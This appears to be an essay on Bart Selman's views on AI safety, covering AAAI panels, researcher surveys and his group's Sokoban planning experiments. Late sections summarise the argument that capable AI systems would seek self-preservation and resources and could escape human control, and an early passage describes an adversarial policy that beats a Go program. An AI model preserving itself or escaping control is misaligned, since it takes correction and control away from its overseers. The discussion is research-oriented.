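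The program that found the Erdős proof was too complicated for anyone to verify, but it wrote out every logical step, and a short, simple program can check them all in a few minutes. Nobody has to trust the original program or grasp the whole argument. Selman had been asking for this kind of verification since 2009, though for whole systems rather than single answers. It works only when the machine's answer can be proved, which rules out most decisions about a patient or an economy.

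Chess was a harder case for Gomes and Selman. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined nearly every line of play some 15 to 20 moves ahead. A person can't follow the calculation but can understand the method and see why it won't lead to a quick defeat. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned by playing against itself and relies heavily on a neural network to judge whether a position looks like a win. AlphaZero is the stronger player, but Gomes and Selman called it less trustworthy because they suspected that certain strange positions might fool it, just as researchers had already found that carefully altered images fool networks that recognise pictures. Their worry about this type of system proved justified in 2022, when Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that nearly always beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program built along AlphaZero's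 lines, by steering it into positions that it misjudged.

Selman repeated the comparison at a public discussion in New York in December 2018, transcribed in Carnegie Council's *Control and Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He hoped designers would give up a little performance for the more trustworthy approach. An audience member asked whether companies and governments competing for an edge would override any standards. Selman answered that foundations were funding humanitarian uses of AI, such as mapping poverty from satellite images. That funding is a reason to expect more good applications, but, like Selman's 2015 case for safeguards, it gives companies no reason to sell a weaker but safer product.

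### An uneven advance

In the 2018 interview with Creighton, Selman distinguished reasoning from pattern recognition. A program that has learned from many pictures can recognise soccer players on a field. A person who sees someone in a soccer kit cycling down a street can use background knowledge to infer that the cyclist is probably a soccer player. Creighton doubted that AI at the time could do this. Selman thought that machines that reasoned more like humans would be able to explain their answers.

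He expected that machines would still be "very much lacking in understanding" in ten years, and that they would have built up the knowledge of a young adult in twenty or thirty. The ten-year prediction already looks too cautious. Current models that accept images handle the cyclist easily, and their makers achieved this mainly by building on learned patterns, the approach Selman had thought researchers would need to break away from.

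Selman told Creighton that machines were already far ahead of people in some kinds of mathematics, where they could take billions of reasoning steps, but well behind in everyday inference. He therefore distrusted any single date for when they would overtake people. At the Carnegie Council, he said he did not expect one superintelligence to arrive soon. He expected specialised systems to come first, in medicine, engineering or driving, and thought they might reach human level one field at a time.

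Selman had taken the same position in January 2017 at FLI's second conference, which he and Horvitz again helped organise. It was held at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met eight years before. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists him on a panel called "Superintelligence: Science or fiction?" with Musk, Bostrom, Hassabis, Russell, Chalmers, Kurzweil, Jaan Tallinn and the author Sam Harris. All nine said that superintelligence was possible and likely to happen, according to The Next Web's *Stephen Hawking thinks AI will cure disease if it doesn't kill us* (2017). They disagreed about how long it would take to get there from human-level AI. Marketing AI Institute's *What Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and Demis Hassabis Think* reports answers ranging from days to years, with Musk at the short end. Selman said that machines would pass people "in a number of areas, but not in all at the same time",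 and called it "an uneven process".

This was a considerable change for Selman, who had co-chaired the sceptical 2009 panel, but the unanimity is little evidence of what the field thought, since FLI chose the speakers and several of them were known for their warnings. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired, began his rebuttal, *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), with the speakers' agreement. He argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so there is no single scale on which a machine could pass humanity. Selman concedes much of this in his answer. His view also makes it less likely that machines will suddenly overtake human abilities across the board, but it does not rule out an intelligence explosion. Good's argument requires machines that are better than people at designing machines, and machines could reach that point while still being bad at housework or conversation.

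### Why part of the field should work on the risk

The conference produced the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 short statements about research, ethics and the longer term. Selman signed them and explained why in *Bart Selman Interview* (Conn, 2017). One principle is that, since there is no consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Selman agreed. He noted that exciting progress in the field had stalled before and that the pace of the previous two or three years might not continue, but he thought it would be wrong to assume that it wouldn't.

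On catastrophic risk he said, "I'm quite certain it's not zero, and the impact could be very high." He thought even a small probability of a very bad outcome deserved serious work, and he wanted a "subcommunity" to study it. This is close to the home-insurance argument of the 2015 research priorities, but it limits how many people should do the work. The request is modest, and a colleague can agree to it without believing that superintelligence is near.

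The weakness of this argument is that any imaginable disaster has a probability above zero. Oren Etzioni later compared Bostrom's reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which high stakes are supposed to make up for low odds, and proposed watching for "canaries", early signs that human-level AI was close. A contributor to *New article from Oren Etzioni*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, replied that watching for canaries fails if they appear only shortly before human-level AI, because safety research takes time too. The wager comparison is also unconvincing once the odds are more than tiny. At one of the Hastings workshops, Russell asked whether people would want work on control to begin now if there were even a ten per cent chance of superintelligence within fifty years. Everyone there agreed that they should take the possibility seriously, although many thought it remote.

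Selman also gave Conn a reason for AI researchers in particular to be involved, which he took from a speaker at a data-science conference. A student had asked why an employee of a company like Google should worry about ethics when the company bears the responsibility. The speaker answered that the person who writes the code is often the only one who knows what is in it, and described car software whose dangers only its programmer had known about. This argument works well for ordinary programs but less well for a network like AlphaZero, whose designers know how they trained it but not exactly what it learned. Selman himself said in the June 2018 New York Times article *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* that AI researchers were building very powerful systems and "cannot understand their impact". Researchers still have the best chance of coming to understand these systems,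 which may be a better argument for involving them.

Selman also worried about people overestimating how intelligent machines are. Banks, courts and traders were already handing decisions to systems with no common sense. He said that a self-driving car has no idea it is driving. A pedestrian may assume that an approaching car will brake at the last moment, as a human driver would, when its vision system has failed to detect them. Selman expected this danger to fade as machines improved. It may fade for the pedestrian, but people can also rely too much on a capable system, because one that is nearly always right gives them little practice in catching its mistakes.

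### Etzioni's survey of AAAI Fellows

The Hastings Center quotes Selman as saying in Puerto Rico that "a majority of AI researchers now express some concern about superintelligence". On his slides he had written only "a good fraction". Etzioni, who had sat on the 2008–09 panel, doubted that the experts were worried at all. In March 2016 he had AAAI put a question to its Fellows, whom it elects for sustained contributions to the field, usually over at least a decade.

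AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the details. The survey had one question. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when we would achieve it. AAAI sent it to 193 Fellows and 80 replied, or 41 per cent:

| Answer | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Within a decade | none |
| Between 10 and 25 years away | 7.5% |
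| More than 25 years away | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni combined the last two groups and concluded that, for 92.5 per cent of respondents, superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". MIT Technology Review published his article in September under a headline stating that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He also complained that gloomy predictions leave out what AI could do for people. He told Inverse that preventable medical error was probably the third-leading cause of death in American hospitals, and that AI could help doctors avoid it.

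Russell had been one of the 80. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Their main objection was that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come, not whether it was dangerous. Russell had chosen "more than 25 years" and was still worried. Most people who worry about climate change are also thinking decades ahead. Russell and Dafoe added that Bostrom had never claimed superintelligence was imminent and would have expected roughly the answers Etzioni got. They also argued that studying AI's risks doesn't mean overlooking its benefits, just as a nuclear engineer can study meltdowns without overlooking cheap electricity.

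Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Bostrom had asked about danger. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012–13 that included the hundred most-cited AI researchers. According to Dafoe and Russell, more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level machines would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. This is better evidence on the point in dispute, but it is limited because only 29 of the hundred answered.

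Etzioni replied in November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, but maintained that scientists should judge claims about AI risk by data. His data can support the conclusion that few senior researchers expected superintelligence before about 2041, which is narrower than his headline. The answer "more than 25 years" covers people who expect it in thirty years as well as those who expect it in three hundred, and there was no option for people who didn't know. Forecasts have shortened a good deal since. In 2025 the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, forecast systems better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, as Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight* reported, though the average expert still expected a longer wait.

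Another 2016 survey, of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, did include questions about harm. AI Impacts reports that the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI would be extremely bad overall. Nearly half wanted more safety research, and only 11 per cent thought the field already gave it too much priority. These answers fit Selman's view of his colleagues better than Etzioni's. But the respondents were much less enthusiastic about doing the work themselves, or at least about doing it soon. According to figures in Slate Star Codex, after reading a description of the problem of machines with badly chosen goals, 63 per cent rated working on it now as less valuable than working on other problems in the field, and about 8 per cent rated it as more valuable.

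## Selman as AAAI president, and where the field stands, 2020–2026

Selman became AAAI's president in 2020. During his term, he gave Lucas Perry a long interview for the Future of Life Institute's podcast, published as *Bart Selman on the Promises and Perils of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Early in the interview, he described a result from his research group that had surprised him. A neural network had learned to solve puzzles far beyond the reach of earlier planning programs, but it had not learned something that people notice in their first minute of play.

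### The Sokoban experiment

The puzzle was Sokoban, a 1981 computer game set in a warehouse. The player moves around a walled grid and has to push every box onto a marked square. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In its general form, Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time.

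A program like AlphaZero learns from wins, which it gets by playing copies of itself that are as weak as it is. The box-pushing puzzle Sokoban has no opponent, and a beginner that pushes boxes at random will never stumble on a solution hundreds of pushes long, so it gets no reward to learn from. Feng, Gomes and Selman (2020), in *Solving Hard AI Planning Instances Using Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by starting with easier versions of the puzzle they wanted to solve, with the same walls but only two of the boxes and two of the marked squares, chosen at random. Given a board, the network assigned a probability to each possible push and estimated how many pushes remained. A search program used these estimates to decide which lines to explore, and the network then trained on the search results. When the success rate stopped improving, the researchers added a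 box. After about nine hours the program solved a sixteen-box puzzle that Sokolution, a specialised Sokoban solver, had failed to solve. It solved four of the six hard puzzles they tried.

A year later the group automated the choice of practice puzzles. Feng, Gomes and Selman (2021), in *A Novel Automated Curriculum Strategy to Solve Hard Sokoban Planning Instances*, kept a running record h of how often the program had recently solved each one, from 0 for never to 1 for always. After a new attempt, with s = 1 for a success and s = 0 for a failure, the puzzle earned a score of

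(s − h)².

A puzzle scores 0 if the program always fails it or always solves it. A first success on a puzzle that it had always failed scores 1. The program favoured high-scoring puzzles, so it trained at the edge of its ability. It solved 179 of 225 test puzzles that none of four specialised solvers had solved within ten minutes, while the earlier approach solved 30. More time would not have helped the older solvers much. The researchers estimated that one of them, Sokolution, would have needed 682 days to solve a puzzle with a 210-step solution.

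Selman told Perry that the puzzles took 1,500 to 2,000 steps. The papers report plans of a few hundred pushes, and the second mentions 2,000 only as the length at which the search stopped. He may also have been counting the player's walking moves, which far outnumber the pushes.

Selman's main point was that the network never learned the concept of a corner. He said it avoided a particular corner only if it had seen a box get stuck there, and would still push boxes into new corners. His students did not believe this until they ran the experiment. In the 2020 paper, however, Feng and colleagues wrote that their method can discover that corners are dead ends and apply the lesson widely within a puzzle. The two accounts may be compatible, because each network in that paper trained on a single layout whose walls never moved, so it could learn which squares were dead ends without any general concept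 of a corner.

Better-documented gaps in the networks' abilities support him. As the network learned to solve versions with more boxes, it got worse at those with few, which the 2020 paper compares to a chess grandmaster suddenly losing to beginners. *Left Heavy Tails and the Effectiveness of the Policy and Value Networks* (2022) measured how well Sokoban networks avoid dead ends. The network that proposes pushes ranked the correct push above every fatal one in 68 to 93 per cent of cases, depending on the test, while the network that estimates the remaining distance did so in only about 40 per cent.

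### From corners to values

Selman saw the missing corner as a small example of the alignment problem. People train a system towards an objective and assume it will learn everything a person would learn along the way. He said the system "will pass the final test", but perhaps in a way nobody expected. Perry suggested imagining that people found it morally abhorrent to push boxes into corners, and Selman accepted the comparison.

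The Sokoban example probably understates the problem. The network had the right goal and only lacked a fact about how to reach it. Pushing a box into the wrong corner makes the puzzle unsolvable, so the network eventually loses reward for the mistake and training can correct it. A misaligned system may have all the facts but pursue a goal that leaves something out. If using corners were immoral but didn't prevent a solution, the network could keep using them and still get a perfect score.

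The 2021 paper addresses the second kind of failure in its broader impact statement. Feng and colleagues wrote that designers who put planning programs into self-driving cars, for example, must make sure that both the goals and the actions leading to them fit human values. They added that a plan is a concrete list of actions, which people can inspect and simulate before anyone carries it out. This is an advantage over a system that acts at once, though a plan several hundred steps long takes work to inspect. Both papers acknowledge support connected with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety research centre that Selman had co-founded.

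Selman's everyday example was social media. The algorithms that choose what people see are simple. They show a video to a few users and spread it if those users keep watching. They still helped spread fake news, because the companies had one objective, attention, and made money from it. He wanted designers to give systems several objectives and also find out what knowledge the systems rely on to meet them. He doubted that a law could simply require this. He said that a right to an explanation sounds good, but that a developer can ask a system for an explanation that leaves out gender and race, and will get a plausible answer that may not be true.

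Selman also thought alignment researchers passed too quickly over the question of whose values a machine should have. Even within one country, people disagree about matters he would have expected to be universal, such as equality. A method for reliably giving a machine the right values would not settle which values those were. He still hoped very capable systems could help, because people often fail to understand an opponent's position and a machine might be able to model everyone's.

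### Strong in mathematics, less clearly so in politics

In the interview Selman called superintelligence more or less inevitable and again expected it to be uneven. He could imagine machines vastly better than people at mathematics, scientific discovery and weighing many conflicting criteria. But he was not convinced that any machine would surpass people in everything, and compared superintelligence to a brilliant dinner companion who is impressive on some subjects and ordinary on the rest. He thought the question of what to do about income inequality might be as hard for a superintelligence as for people, and he doubted that a superintelligent politician would win every debate.

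Perry objected that a machine more intelligent than all of humanity could run perhaps ten thousand human minds inside itself. Its intelligence would then include human intelligence, and the machine would surely be better at everything. Selman replied that its superiority would show only on the right questions. Perry then pointed out that the fields on Selman's list come with a given objective, such as a theorem to prove, while an argument about inequality is partly about what the objective should be.

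That distinction explains why there may be no superintelligent answer to a moral question, but a superintelligence could still have unusual political influence, because a machine can be extremely persuasive without a correct theory of justice. Selman came close to admitting this later in the interview, when he hoped that smart systems would sort out some ethical disputes and then convince everybody.

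The mathematical part of his forecast has held up very well. By December 2026, AI has proved major conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, while capable models still make mistakes on tasks that people find easy. His political prediction is harder to check, because people who disagree about inequality would also disagree about whether a machine had answered well.

Selman's timeline now looks too slow. He predicted AGI in 20 to 25 years, between 2041 and 2046, and expected it to emerge as specialised systems merged, first combining two or three skills and eventually a thousand. Companies instead trained single models on enormous amounts of varied data, and one such model can now write software, prove theorems and translate. His dates may still prove right, because the remaining weaknesses could take a long time to remove. But he also gave a good reason not to rely on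 them when he said he had learned "never to say that deep learning can't do something", because a few years later it could.

Selman did not quite follow that rule with translation. He predicted researchers would discover that translation networks understand "next to nothing" about a text and have only found a clever way to turn one string of words into another. Current language models can translate a text, summarise it, answer questions about it and point out its contradictions. People can still deny that the models understand the text, but they can't base that on the claim that the models only convert strings.

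Research on Sokoban also counts against the idea that a network trained on a single objective learns only tricks. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examines a different Sokoban network, trained by trial and error. Nobody told it to plan, but researchers can read its planned moves from its internal activity, and it solves more puzzles when given extra time before its first move. This work fits Selman's wish to find out what networks learn, though this one had learned more than he might have guessed.

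### What Selman wanted from AAAI

Looking back at the 2008–09 panel, Selman said that worrying about alignment had been premature then because AI was still an academic subject. This is in tension with the insurance argument he had backed in 2015, that work on safety should start before there is any sign of danger. By 2021, he thought, most AI researchers accepted safety and alignment as legitimate topics. Funding agencies in the United States, Europe and China were funding such work, most AI courses covered it, and some job candidates in his department gave talks on it.

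As AAAI president, Selman wanted thinking about safety to become a routine part of AI research. AAAI had begun asking authors to consider how the work they submitted might affect society. Selman also wanted every research proposal to say whether safety, fairness or alignment was relevant and, if so, what the project could contribute. This went further than the "subcommunity" he had asked for in 2017, because it would give every researcher a small part of the work.

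AI researchers had paid much less attention to existential risk. Selman had not seen a paper on the subject among the roughly 10,000 submissions to the AAAI conference. He could not have read them all, so there may have been some, but they were plainly not common. He said there was room for them and encouraged people to send position papers.

Selman also supported a more expensive plan, a national AI infrastructure through which universities and other organisations would share large datasets and computing power, so that a few companies would not end up doing all the advanced research. He regarded it as the key part of a 20-year roadmap for American AI research that AAAI had helped produce. He connected it with safety when he said that he would have liked outside researchers to "probe the brain of AlphaZero", which they could not do because DeepMind had not made it available.

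He wanted the same openness between countries. He argued that American and Chinese researchers both gain from better medical AI, and that the more people examine a system from different angles, the more likely they are to find its faults and agree on common safeguards. He pointed to synthetic biology, where he thought openness had helped scientists manage risks. In his view, agreements on autonomous weapons could come first and create channels for discussing other dangers later.

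Perry replied that sharing the most advanced systems would bring AGI closer and put it in the hands of people who might misuse it. Selman conceded both points but thought the United States and China were large enough to advance quickly even if they shared nothing. Perry then asked why anyone would share a machine that could make all further discoveries by itself. Selman had said that scientists share because they need their colleagues' next results, but the owner of such a machine would not need them. He answered that even a dominant country would still face other countries' nuclear weapons. That gives the owner a reason to be cautious but hardly a reason to publish. Selman's case for letting outsiders test a system is stronger than his case for giving it away, and he had wanted outside testing for AlphaZero.

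### From the 2023 letter to the 2025 panel

In 2023 Selman and Horvitz signed an open letter on AAAI's website with seventeen other past, present and incoming presidents of the society. They called for "a balanced perspective" and began with AI's benefits, from cancer screening to protein structures. Their list of concerns covers errors, bias, privacy, malicious use and jobs, but not loss of control or extinction. Edward Feigenbaum, who had been one of the doubters in 2015, also signed.

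The signatories' practical requests were close to what Selman had sought as president. They wanted governments to fund university research on large models, and they wanted companies to give academics access to their models and share safety information. They asked AAAI to include tracks on responsibility and ethics in its main conferences. They also suggested using AI to provide oversight, much as Selman had in Puerto Rico.

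AAAI's next broad review of the field discussed control much more openly. Francesca Rossi, then AAAI's president, convened a panel on the future of AI research in 2024, and AAAI (2025) published the panel's findings the following March. Selman, Horvitz, Mackworth, Tambe and Etzioni served on both this panel and the 2008–09 one. Ethics and safety had become one of the report's seventeen topics, and Stuart Russell and Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University led the chapter on it.

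The 2009 panelists doubted that people would lose control of intelligent machines on a large scale. Russell and Conitzer present the argument that this could happen. People find it very hard to specify objectives correctly, so a capable system is likely to pursue an objective that differs from theirs, and it would have reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources. They quote Alan Turing's 1951 remark that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". They think the field lacks the technical and regulatory means to deal with the ethical and safety risks of AI. They ask how to recognise the early signs of a system escaping human control, and whether formal verification, which Selman had favoured since 2009, is "hopeless in the age of neural networks".

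Rossi's panel presented its findings as the opinions of its members, so the chapter is not a statement by the whole field. Russell had also been making this argument for a decade. But AAAI's 2009 report had given the sceptical conclusion without the argument, and in 2025 the society published the argument.

The panel also surveyed AAAI's community and received 475 responses, about a fifth of them from students. Two-thirds of respondents worked mainly in academia and just over half were in North America. On ethics and safety, 67.5 per cent called the topic relevant or very relevant to their own research. Seventy-five per cent chose misinformation when asked about the most pressing ethical challenges, and 58 per cent thought research on AI ethics lacked resources. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on, so these figures may overstate interest across the field.

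Seventy-six per cent of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current methods would be enough to achieve AGI. TechSpot reported that 77 per cent prioritised an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly, and that 82 per cent wanted public ownership of any AGI that private companies developed. But 70 per cent opposed halting AGI research until full safety mechanisms existed. Most respondents therefore wanted to pursue AGI research and safety work together, as Selman did. He ended the 2021 interview by warning against letting fear of the risks stop people from developing AI's benefits.

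Selman has continued to stress the benefits of AI. In a panel discussion described in *AI's Path Forward* (Griffin, 2025), he welcomed the "reintegration" of language, vision, learning, reasoning and planning, which had become separate subjects. He had expected this when he spoke in Puerto Rico ten years earlier. The panelists preferred to describe AGI as a spectrum of abilities rather than a single event. They discussed safety and governance partly because AI systems may help develop their successors, which is the first step in Good's argument.

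### What researchers worry about most

A much larger survey suggests that extreme risks are still a minority concern. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed 4,260 responses from people who had recently written AI papers. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the free-text answers into categories:

| Main worry | Share of answers |
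|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |

The last three rows add up to less than 9 per cent, even if no answer was counted in more than one of them. Yet 51 per cent of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 24 per cent disagreed. Those who agreed were more likely to worry about existential risk or alignment, but also to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

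O'Donovan and colleagues take the low figure as a sign that existential risk gets too much attention. But the question measures what comes to mind first, not how likely people think a catastrophe is. Someone who gives human extinction a 5 per cent chance may still worry more about fake news, which already exists. In a 2023 survey by AI Impacts that asked for probabilities, half the respondents put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 5 per cent or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Tom Dietterich declined to take part because he thought the questions were framed from the viewpoint of people who fear an AI catastrophe. The two results are compatible, since many researchers accept that the risk is real but few name it as their main concern.

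Both surveys are also getting old. O'Donovan and colleagues collected their answers in June and July 2024, when AI was far less capable than it is now. Only about 5 per cent of the people they invited completed the questionnaire.

Their results also bear on a danger Selman described in 2021. He feared that AI would become so useful and "commercially valuable" that companies would push alignment into the background. He did not expect this of companies that make self-driving cars, which need safe products because nobody will ride in dangerous ones. But a trading firm profits from keeping its system secret, and may create risks that nobody outside can see. In the 2026 paper, two-thirds of researchers agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects, which suggests that commercial success has not made them indifferent. A majority also thought that the technology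 industry had too much say in what AI research is about. One academic who answered AAAI's survey complained that students graduate and "do exactly the opposite of what the world needs right now".
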